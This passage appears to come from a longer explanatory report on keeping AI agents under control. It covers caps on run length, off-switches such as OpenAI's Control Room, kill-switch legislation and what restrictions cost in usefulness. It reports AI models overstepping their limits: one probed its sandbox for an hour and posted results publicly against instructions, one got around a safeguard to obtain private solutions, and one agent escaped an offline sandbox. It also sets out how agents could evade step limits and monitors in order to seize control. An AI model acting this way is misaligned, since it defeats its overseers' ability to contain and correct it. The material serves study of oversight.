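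These numbers also illustrate a problem with raising T one step at a time. A myopic agent with k = 50 and r = 2 works honestly in every run of up to 100 steps. Regulators would see no misbehaviour in runs of 100 steps and approve 101, the first length at which the agent gains by seizing control. Osogami notes that agents may recognise tests and behave harmlessly in them, but this agent would pass the tests without recognising them.

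### Short runs that add up to a long one

The calculation assumes that nothing carries over from one run to the next. With the same 80-step limit, an agent might instead care about later episodes and keep whatever control it has gained. If it seizes control, it earns 60 instead of 80 in the first run but 160 instead of 80 in the second, so it is ahead after two runs.

Even a strict limit on steps is weaker if an agent can save its progress between runs. Suppose seizing control takes 50 steps. An agent limited to 20 steps per run can't do it in one run, but it can finish during the third. It doesn't need a built-in memory, because it can store its progress in a shared file, a calendar entry or an email that the next run will read. The agent must still have a goal that extends beyond the current run. A myopic agent, which cares only about reward in the current run, would have no reason to give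 up that reward to help a later one.

Copies can also get around the limit within a single run. If the work divides neatly, three copies limited to 20 steps each can complete a 50-step task. A person can also make the limit ineffective, for example when a clerk clicks "continue" every time the agent reaches its 40-action cap without checking what it has done.

To handle several agents, Osogami proposes counting their connected actions together. If one agent passes its results to another, the actions of both belong to a single *action graph*, and the cap applies to the size of the graph. A central program that coordinates the agents can keep this count. Without one, the agents would have to report their actions to each other. Osogami says he has no solution for agents that end up cooperating by chance.

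He also criticises limits on computation because an agent may store the results of one run and use them in another, which makes it unclear what counts as a single run. The same criticism applies to a cap on actions unless somebody tracks what passes between runs. Wiping the agent's memory after each run makes this tracking easier, but it forces the agent to restart every unfinished job.

### OpenAI's long-running model

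In 2026, OpenAI used an internal model that it had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model disproved the well-known Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when the company let some staff use the model under monitoring.

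Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier in their sandbox, but the new one often kept trying. In one evaluation it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found an improvement that several later record-setting entries drew on. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to post them publicly, after spending an hour looking for a weakness in the sandbox.

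The persistence that makes such a model good at research also makes it try harder to get past a barrier. If a time limit had stopped the run half an hour into the search for a weakness, the posting would not have happened. But a limit that tight, set from the start, might well have prevented the discovery too.

OpenAI also found that approving actions one at a time was not enough. Many safety systems work this way, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user about sensitive ones. In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions, and when a safeguard stopped its first attempt, it took further steps to get around it. OpenAI says the case shows how each step can look acceptable on its own while the whole sequence has a result nobody would have approved. This supports Osogami's view that the danger is in the sequence, but it doesn't show that the sequence's length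 is the best measure of that danger.

The company paused access and made four changes. It built new evaluations from the incidents, trained the model further, gave users a better view of what the model was doing during long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. None of these changes caps how long the model may run. The human steps in when the monitor raises an alarm, whereas under Osogami's proposal the human would step in after T actions, whether or not there was an alarm.

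Part of the further training aimed to help the models remember instructions during long runs. OpenAI had found that they were worse at this in long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. This is another argument for short runs, and it applies even to an agent with no incentive to seek control. Such an agent could still post outside the internal chat because it had forgotten the rule against doing so.

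To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. It reports that they caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and it judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one miss, the model tried, without good reason, to enter other employees' computing environments, but failed. A stricter judge might have rated that as more severe. OpenAI then restored limited access, and had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks when it published the account. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from the developer, gives no rates and covers only limited internal use. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the same month.

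### What fits under a time limit

To choose a cap, developers need to know how much an agent can do before reaching it. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

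The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI runs. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they need fewer actions. An agent that works five times as fast as a person could do ten hours of human work under a two-hour cap. A cap based on how long a dangerous task takes a person will therefore be much too high, and so will a cap based on how many actions a person needs.

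Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data as of October 2026, lists a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At 80% success, the horizon is only about 70 minutes. The 80% figure is more useful to someone delegating work, but for someone trying to prevent harm, even 50% is too high a threshold, because one success in five at a dangerous task could be too many. METR's fitted curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so Opus 4.6's figures imply a 20% chance of success on tasks of about 123 hours. This extrapolation deserves little trust, because METR considers even measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks.

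METR has since extended the set. It published its newest evaluations on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

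The rate of improvement seems to be more certain than the horizons themselves. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For Opus 4.6, that gives a range of about 5 to 28 hours.

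A doubling doesn't always represent the same gain in ability, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes it harder to predict when a cap will start to hold back agents that now fail before they reach it.

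Agents do worse on ordinary work than on METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. METR itself warns of such a gap, because its tasks are cleaner than most real work and its human testers know less about each project than the people who normally work on it.

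Results from ordinary work give a developer a better idea of which jobs a cap would interrupt. It is safer to assume the higher benchmark figures when judging which dangerous tasks could still fit under the cap, although METR's tasks don't cover everything that seizing control might involve, such as persuading people.

METR's typical long task is like repairing a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A short cap on each run, together with wiping the AI's memory between runs, prevents harm that requires this kind of work. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because they could be shared out among many people. An attack that can be divided in the same way can be carried out in a thousand short runs, each within its limit.

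## How does an off-switch work, and how fast can it stop an AI?

An off-switch can stop an AI's output within seconds of an order. The longer delays come before the order, while a monitor detects the problem and people decide what to do. In September 2026, OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours after an alert to stop an agent that had got online, and no switch could have recalled the messages it had already sent.

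### Four places to stop an agent

An agent is a model with an ordinary program around it. The program sends the model a description of the situation, the model writes the next action, and the program carries it out and feeds back the result. People can interrupt this loop at the program, the model, the accounts and network links the agent acts through, or the servers.

Stopping the program is the gentlest method, and often the slowest to take effect. According to Omni's *Cancel AI job*, a page of instructions for a commercial AI service, a queued job ends at once, but a running job first finishes its current step, and nobody can cancel a job that is already delivering its results. For the invoice agent, the current step might be the payment the clerk wanted to prevent. Anything the program has started elsewhere also continues, such as a bulk email that the mail server is still sending.

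Cutting off the model stops it from choosing the program's next action, but the program keeps running, and so does any script the model has already written and started. If the invoice agent has started a script that pays 500 invoices one after another, the script will pay the remaining invoices without the model.

Cancelling the agent's credentials, meaning its passwords and digital keys, would stop that script, because the bank would refuse the remaining payments. The model could keep choosing actions, but those that need the bank would fail. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product of this kind from MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries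 to evade it, though this is the vendor's own claim. Cancelling credentials doesn't remove data the agent has already copied to another site.

This method works best if the agent has its own account. If it shares the clerk's login, stopping the agent locks out the clerk too. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends separate identities for agents, and credentials that expire after a set time. An expiring credential cuts the agent off even if nobody has noticed a problem, unless someone has set it to renew automatically.

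Switching off the servers ends everything running on them, including other people's work, and loses any unsaved records. It may still miss part of the AI. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that large models run in many data centres worldwide, that engineers design these centres to keep working when one part fails, and that some may be outside the developer's control. The software that manages such centres commonly restarts a failed job on another machine, so cutting the power to one server may only move the agent. TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'* reports a talk in which Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, called for off-switches in the hardware itself and pointed out that today's safety software is built on the assumption that people can switch the AI off.

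None of these methods can recover a payment that has reached a stranger's account. The company could ask its bank to hold every outgoing payment for three hours, so that anyone who stopped the agent within that time could also cancel the payments. Suppliers would get their money three hours later.

### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI announced Control Room on 9 November 2026. It stops research jobs by cutting off their access to models. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the steps:

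1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or an evaluation. The job's code registers with Control Room under an approved safety case and receives an identifier.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, its code sends a request with this identifier to the *inference engine*, the system that runs the model on the chips.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue. If it may, the model generates the output.
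4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room a stop order with the same identifier, and Control Room marks the job as stopped.
5. The job's code keeps running and can ask for more output. The engine checks again, gets a refusal and generates nothing.

A job may use several models, and its identifier covers all of them. The stop also doesn't rely on the job's own code to carry it out. According to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, OpenAI considers that code a poor place for a critical safeguard, because research jobs are decentralised and change often. Requests can take fewer and more uniform paths through the inference engines.

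If Control Room breaks down, the engines reject every request. Engineers call this *failing closed*. A system that failed open would let research continue during a breakdown, but anyone who could disable Control Room could then disable the off-switch. With failing closed, if the service were down 0.1% of the time, OpenAI's research would go without model output for nearly nine hours a year. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the rule applied to frontier research from the start and that OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, since Control Room can't stop an engine that runs without checking for its permission.

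A stop order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect after it arrives. OpenAI attributes the delay to a cache, a temporary store that helps the system handle the number of requests. Presumably the engines reuse a recent permission instead of checking again, so a stopped job can continue until its last permission expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Control Room covers only research. OpenAI says the system that serves its customers is more centralised and already has ways to take a model down. Control Room also stops only model output, so a script like the one paying 500 invoices would have to be stopped another way. Outsiders have little evidence of how well Control Room works. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how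 many false alerts have led to a stop.

### Detection, decision and execution

The 35 seconds are only the last part of the delay. The full delay is

detection time + decision time + execution time,

and an off-switch prevents a particular harm only if this total is shorter than the time the agent needs to cause it.

On 20 September 2026, during training on an information-search task, the OpenAI agent that got outside its offline copy of the web began sending questions to an outside chatbot. According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing tighter controls on 18 August. Stan reports that the monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have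 stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives nearly the same times.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the agent took one action every ten seconds.

| Stage | Time | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| First successful query to alert | 12 minutes | 72 |
| Alert to acknowledgement | 3 minutes | 18 |
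| Acknowledgement to manual stop | about 147 minutes | about 880 |
| Control Room's longest delay after an order | 35 seconds | 3 or 4 |

The 147 minutes include both deciding to stop the run and stopping it. The decision probably took most of that time, since OpenAI, as quoted by NDTV, says the failed automatic stop led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff may have assumed the run didn't need to be stopped because it hadn't stopped automatically.

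Control Room would therefore have made little difference if a person had still needed two and a half hours to give the order. If the monitor had given the order automatically, the agent would have taken about 76 actions after its first successful query, instead of about 970. The damage seems to have been slight. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France.

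Ten days before the incident, Axios reported that OpenAI's responders had to pause suspicious activity unless they established within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If that rule covered this run, they should have paused it after about 180 actions, but it continued for two more hours.

A response that takes two and a half hours is sometimes fast enough. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. With that much warning, even a confused response could have come in time. But some harmful actions, such as a bank transfer, take only seconds, so people need to block them beforehand or delay their effect. After the breach, OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

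A fast switch is also useless if nobody detects a reason to press it. In a test for its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. These figures cover one monitoring system and a model from February, so they are weak evidence of detection rates at other laboratories, or even at Anthropic now.

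### False alarms

An automatic stop removes the time a person would take to decide, but it will also interrupt harmless work. Suppose a monitor watches 10,000 runs a day and one of them is dangerous. If the monitor catches 90% of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will raise about 100 false alarms a day and, on average, 0.9 real ones. At 15 minutes each, checking every alarm would take about 25 hours of staff time a day.

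Stopping first can still be the better policy. Write p for the chance that an alarm is real, H for the harm a stop would then prevent, and C for the cost of stopping a harmless run. Stopping on every alarm is worthwhile if

pH > (1 − p)C.

With the numbers above, H has to be at least 111 times C. If a pause costs $20 in lost computing time, it is worthwhile whenever the harm would exceed about $2,200. If the stop destroys a training run worth $5 million, the harm would have to exceed $555 million.

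Automatic stops are much easier to justify when people can resume the run afterwards. OpenAI chose this arrangement for the monitor on its long-running model. Pausing works less well when the job can't be delayed, such as when a customer is on the phone. Frequent false alarms may also teach users to resume the run without checking the cause.

### Who may press the switch, and who depends on the AI

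In Omni's product, only a job's owner or an administrator may cancel it. This protects users from colleagues who might cancel their jobs by mistake, but it could slow the response when someone else is the first to see a problem. A company could instead let many people pause an agent but allow only a few people, who are responsible for the risk, to approve a restart. A mistaken pause would then waste only a little time.

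IT Brew points out that when a company buys an agent, it may be unclear whether the supplier or the customer's head of IT should switch it off. The supplier can see that the same fault has appeared at twenty customers, while the customer knows that the agent is halfway through the monthly payroll. A contract can give both the right to stop the agent, but they need to agree on this, and on whom to call at night, before an emergency.

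Stopping an AI can itself cause harm. Suppose the invoice agent also pays the staff, and the company stops it after 120 of 200 payments. The other 80 employees don't get their wages. If the clerk restarts the job from the beginning, 120 employees get paid twice. A record of completed payments prevents the double payment, and an older program that can take over would pay the remaining employees. Waiting for a convenient point to stop would also help, but it would give a misaligned agent more time to act.

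An off-switch is attractive to attackers because anyone who gains control of it can shut down every service that depends on the AI. Narrow switches limit this damage. Halting one session disrupts one user, while halting a model that thousands of companies rely on could interrupt hospitals and power suppliers.

### Copies that no provider can switch off

A provider's off-switch works because every request goes through computers the provider controls. Some developers instead publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on a private machine, where the software doesn't check for the developer's permission. The developer can remove the download page and forbid further use, but copies already downloaded keep working.

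Whoever runs a copy of an AI can still switch it off, and a cloud company can shut down copies on the servers it rents out. Stopping every copy would require finding every machine that runs one. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet globally. He advises companies to control their own agents and defend themselves against everyone else's.

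A switch built into the chips could stop a model no matter who had downloaded it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, proposed chips that work only with a valid operating licence. Refusing to renew the licence would stop any model running on those chips. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass it. Axios also says that countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that all cutting-edge AI chips contained the technology. Chips already in use without the mechanism would keep working. Whoever issued the licences would also have great power over everyone else's computing, which seems to me at least as hard a problem as the engineering.

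### What laws and official orders require

Legislators usually call an off-switch for AI a kill switch. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so drafting began before the disclosure.

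The bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. They would have to be able to stop the system's output, cut off users and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Department of Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a system down or moving its work to a backup.

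The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The term includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. It also covers interference with a shutdown order and a system's pursuit of a goal its developer didn't intend, so the Secretary wouldn't always have to wait for harm. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. Defying it could cost up to $20 million a day. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from the system would take in more than that each day, though the government could also go to court.

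The definition excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". *Red-teaming* is a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses. The Hugging Face breach began in a test, and the September run was part of training, so it is unclear whether either would count. The bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that an agent loose on the internet is no longer in a test. The bill sets no maximum time for stopping a system.

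On 6 August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). PolicyRisk's bill-tracking page, *AI Kill Switch Act*, still listed it as in committee at the end of August. In the Senate, John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave the switch with the companies. Stan reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order on 18 September, without waiting for Congress, directing state officials to advance an off-switch for frontier models and to check regularly that it works. Because the order is addressed to officials, it doesn't by itself require companies to install anything.

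Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Once the rules for these systems apply, the people overseeing them must be able to interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts them "in a safe state". This requirement suits cases like the half-finished payroll better than a simple duty to shut down would. But the Act largely exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, the stage at which OpenAI's September incident happened.

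At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The pledge doesn't require a way to halt a model that is already running, though some newspapers described it as a kill switch.

### Testing the switch

OpenAI expected the September run to stop automatically and found out during a real incident that it wouldn't. A *stand-down drill*, in which staff halt a harmless job as if it were dangerous, can reveal such a fault earlier. The drill should start with the alert, because a drill that starts with pressing the button measures only how long the shutdown itself takes. If staff don't know it is a drill, it will also show whether they feel entitled to stop a colleague's expensive run.

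A few successful drills are weak evidence that an off-switch is reliable. A switch that fails one time in ten will still pass 30 drills in a row about 4% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 successes in a row. A laboratory can run that many drills automatically on small test jobs, but probably can't run 300 that require waking its staff. Drills on harmless jobs also don't test whether the switch works when the AI tries to avoid being stopped, which needs a different kind of test.

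## How much usefulness do restrictions cost?

How much a restriction reduces usefulness depends mostly on whether the job needs what the restriction removes. Agents can solve self-contained coding problems almost perfectly without the internet. But in a test of twelve coding agents, ordinary company security rules lowered success by 7 to 18 percentage points. A firm limit can save time, though, because people no longer have to approve every step.

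### Karnofsky's case for tools

People value agents because they can act, but the access that makes them useful also lets them do harm. A bank password that lets an invoice agent pay suppliers also lets it pay strangers. A rule at the bank can allow the first and block the second, but only if someone can write down the difference in advance.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people could get most of the benefit of advanced AI without letting it act at all. His second objection to the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of AI, was that it seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent (reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*).

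An agent and a tool both start by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows a person the calculation, with the likely consequences and the alternatives. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and that even a very advanced AI could work this way and be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

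*Tools versus agents* illustrates the idea with an AI that has to prevent human suffering and finds two plans: killing all humans and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a tool would show both to a person, who could reject the first.

A tool in this sense is an AI that can act only by sending messages. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* therefore treats it as a kind of Oracle. Like other Oracles, it can give a harmful answer that persuades its reader. For example, its summary of a plan might leave out the worst side effect. A tool is less useful mainly because people have to carry out every plan themselves.

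### Gwern's reply

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), gives two reasons to expect agents to outperform tools. One is that people are slow. Suppose the invoice agent prepares a payment in a minute and the clerk takes another minute to approve it. Removing the clerk's approval would make the work twice as fast. If a better model prepares the payment in six seconds, the job takes 66 seconds with the approval and six without, so removing it would make the work eleven times as fast.

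If people account for a share h of the total time, improving the AI cannot speed up the whole job by more than a factor of 1/h, a limit known as Amdahl's law. As the AI improves, its users gain more by removing the human. A company that has a clerk check its AI's payments can reduce the delay by having the clerk check only large ones, but the small ones then go out unchecked.

Gwern adds that a human check can eventually lower quality. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as a team, he says that from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Chess favours his argument, though, because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, whereas a clerk may know things about what the company wants that nobody has told the agent.

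His other reason is that acting helps an AI think. A system that can choose its actions can decide which data to study, how long to work on a question and when to look something up. Similarly, in statistics, a trial that can stop as soon as the result is clear often needs far fewer subjects than one with a fixed size. A tool without any such choices would therefore give worse answers as well as leave more work to its users.

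Gwern also offers a short proof that an agent can do anything a tool can do, and sometimes more, because it can always decline to act. This is the same inequality as the one for A and A′, and it likewise doesn't show that the agent will choose the result its users would prefer.

Gwern was right that companies would build more agentic AI systems. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, explains that AI laboratories do this because it makes business sense and their users want it. But Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer doesn't depend on whether they sell.

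### Competition and the pressure to loosen limits

If agents outperform tools, a company that restricts its AI heavily may lose customers to one that doesn't. Gwern concludes that a world with only tool AIs would be unstable. Regulation or fear of disaster might slow the shift from tools to agents, but he expects the pressure to build agents never to go away.

Some of this pressure comes from users and would exist even without rival companies. Anthropic's coding agent used to ask for approval before most actions by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all these requests, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about commands.

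AI companies sometimes restrict themselves even when a competitor does not. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made such a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI still paused again in September. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom said that how long OpenAI's restraint lasted would depend partly on market pressure, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public.

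Whether competition defeats restraint depends on what each side loses when nobody holds back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, argues in the tenth essay of his series that AI development need not be a prisoner's dilemma. In his simple model, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first and 60% if its competitor does. If the competitor is racing, the country has reason to race too. But if neither races, the risk falls to 10%. A country that then raced alone would add 40 percentage points to the risk of its own destruction, and winning may not justify that.

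Racing and restraint can therefore both be stable, and each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other. Carlsmith warns that a side that doesn't believe in the danger will race whatever it expects the other to do.

Carlsmith's model concerns the pace of AI development, and it applies to limits on agents only where the harm would reach everyone. If a rival sells a reckless invoice agent, the rival's customers lose money and the careful company loses nothing. The careful company therefore lacks the reason to hold back that Carlsmith describes, and it may well loosen its own limits to win those customers. A legal minimum for both companies would remove that pressure, and Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such rules within a single country.

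### Jobs that lose little

A restriction barely reduces an AI's usefulness if it only blocks access the job doesn't need. For example, an AI can summarise a contract or sort invoices just as well without a bank password.

Even some difficult work can be done with almost no network access. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of 642 programming tasks, the agents could connect only to the model itself. The four best systems still solved between 96.9% and 99.4% of the tasks. An open network couldn't have raised any score above 100%, so the restriction lowered these scores by at most 3.1 points. On the 51 tasks classed as hard, the same four systems solved 88% to 98%, so the restriction could have lowered those scores by as much as 12 points.

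Comparing scores with and without a connection can overstate how much usefulness agents lose when they are disconnected, because they can use the connection to find the answers. *GameLogicBench* (2026) ran five set-ups on programming tasks taken from public projects, both with the network open and with it closed. In four of the five, the agents retrieved the published source code, and all four scored higher with the network open. An audit of an early version of *DoGBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write software documentation, found that 31% of runs had retrieved the original change the task was based on.

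Finding an existing solution online spoils a test, but a user at work may be delighted if the agent does it. The higher scores with a connection are therefore a fair guide to how much it helps with problems that somebody has already solved in public, but they overstate how much it helps with new ones.

### Twelve coding agents under company security rules

The most informative measurement is in *Permission Denied*, by Davidovich, Amar and colleagues at the company Accomplish AI (2026). They gave twelve coding agents the same 89 tasks under three sets of rules, with three attempts at each task. Under the first set, the agents had full administrator rights and an open network. Under the second, they lost only the administrator rights. The third also restricted the network to an allowlist and file changes to a small workspace. The operating system enforced the rules, and nobody told the agents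 about them.

Every agent did worse under the strictest rules. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. The table gives full figures for two agents, which the rules affected differently. Its last column divides the cost by the number of tasks solved.

| Agent and rules | Tasks solved | Cost of all 89 tasks | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
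| GPT-5.6 Luna, unrestricted | 71.9% | $13.28 | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no administrator rights | 56.6% | $14.25 | $0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, strictest rules | 53.9% | $15.41 | $0.32 |
| Grok 4.5, unrestricted | 82.0% | $46.20 | $0.63 |
| Grok 4.5, no administrator rights | 73.0% | $81.59 | $1.26 |
| Grok 4.5, strictest rules | 74.9% | $123.49 | $1.85 |

Under the restrictions, Grok 4.5 kept most of its success rate, but each solved task cost almost three times as much. Luna's total cost hardly rose, but it solved a quarter fewer tasks. A company that chose an agent by its unrestricted scores could easily pick the wrong one for the restrictions it imposes.

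Losing administrator rights accounted for nearly all of the drop in both agents' success. Adding the limits on the network and files lowered Luna's success by another 2.7 points, while Grok's rose slightly, probably by chance. This is good news for connection limits, at least on tasks like these. But the strictest rules still allowed connections to an approved list of sites, so we can't tell from this result how much a complete disconnection would lower success.

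Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest rules because they required something the rules forbade, so even a perfect agent would have lost 7.9 percentage points. For another 32, the standard solution no longer worked. The researchers found other solutions to these tasks, but the agents often didn't. They typically kept trying until time ran out or finished with a wrong solution, rather than stopping early. Telling them about the rules at the start might have saved some of this effort, though the study didn't test that.

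The scoring programs also rejected some valid solutions under the strictest rules. Correcting these errors would raise the average success rate by about one point, so the true losses are slightly smaller than reported.

Earlier studies each tested a single set of rules. Davidovich and colleagues cite a 2025 study of CaMeL, a design that enforces a fixed security policy on an agent's use of tools. CaMeL lowered success by several points and had a 2.8-fold overhead in tokens. They also cite a system called Progent, whose developers reported that agents stayed about as useful as before.

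### A simulated exchange rate

None of these studies measured how much harm the rules prevented. Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, puts numbers on both sides, but only in a simulation. The *control tax* is what it costs to add safety measures to an AI system. Lim simulated 1.35 million cases in which an agent handles disputed payments. With a full set of tools, the agents failed catastrophically in 4.48% of cases and succeeded in 84.51%. With a restricted set, catastrophic failures fell to 0.60% and successes to 60.06%. The exchange rate is

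(84.51 − 60.06) / (4.48 − 0.60) = 24.45 / 3.88 ≈ 6.3.

The restriction therefore lowered the success rate by about 6.3 points for each point it took off the rate of catastrophic failure. In 1,000 cases, it would prevent 39 catastrophes and leave 245 more cases unfinished or wrongly handled. The restriction is worthwhile if an average catastrophe does more than 6.3 times as much damage as a successful case does good.

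The test is harder to pass than it sounds, because "catastrophic" here includes a wrong recommendation on a single disputed payment as well as a threat to the whole payment system. A shop might accept a few more wrong refunds to get 245 more disputes settled, but a central bank wouldn't accept any risk to the payment system for the same gain.

The simulated agents followed scripts, so their failure rates reflect the behaviour Lim gave them, and the ratio isn't evidence about real agents either. A company with its own figures can use the calculation as a template.

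### Limits that fit the job

Developers can preserve more of an agent's usefulness by matching its limits to the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents are valuable because they can work flexibly, which tempts developers to hand over a broad set of tools and passwords at the start. Under *least privilege*, developers instead grant only the access the current step needs. For example, the invoice agent could get bank access only after matching an invoice to an order, and only for that supplier and amount.

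*SkillScope* (2026) tested something similar on agent *skills*, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for particular kinds of task. Many skills allowed more than the job required, but removing the excess permissions broke a substantial amount of legitimate work. The paper's system instead blocked those permissions by default and allowed them when the user's task needed them. All 249 test tasks still worked, and the number in which an agent used excess permissions fell from 249 to 27.

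The invoice table in the first section showed the same pattern. The narrow rule at the bank did not reduce usefulness, while full disconnection reduced it by 3. But how well a limit works when it loosens to fit the task depends on how accurately the task's needs are judged. If a request is ambiguous or an attacker has altered it, the limit may allow more than the user intended.

Limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation.

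Isolation can make a product less reliable too. Anthropic first ran the whole of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, inside a virtual computer on the user's machine. Whenever that virtual computer failed to start, the product was unusable. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company later moved the part that talks to the user out of the virtual computer and left only code execution inside, which had little effect on security.

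### What OpenAI's pauses cost

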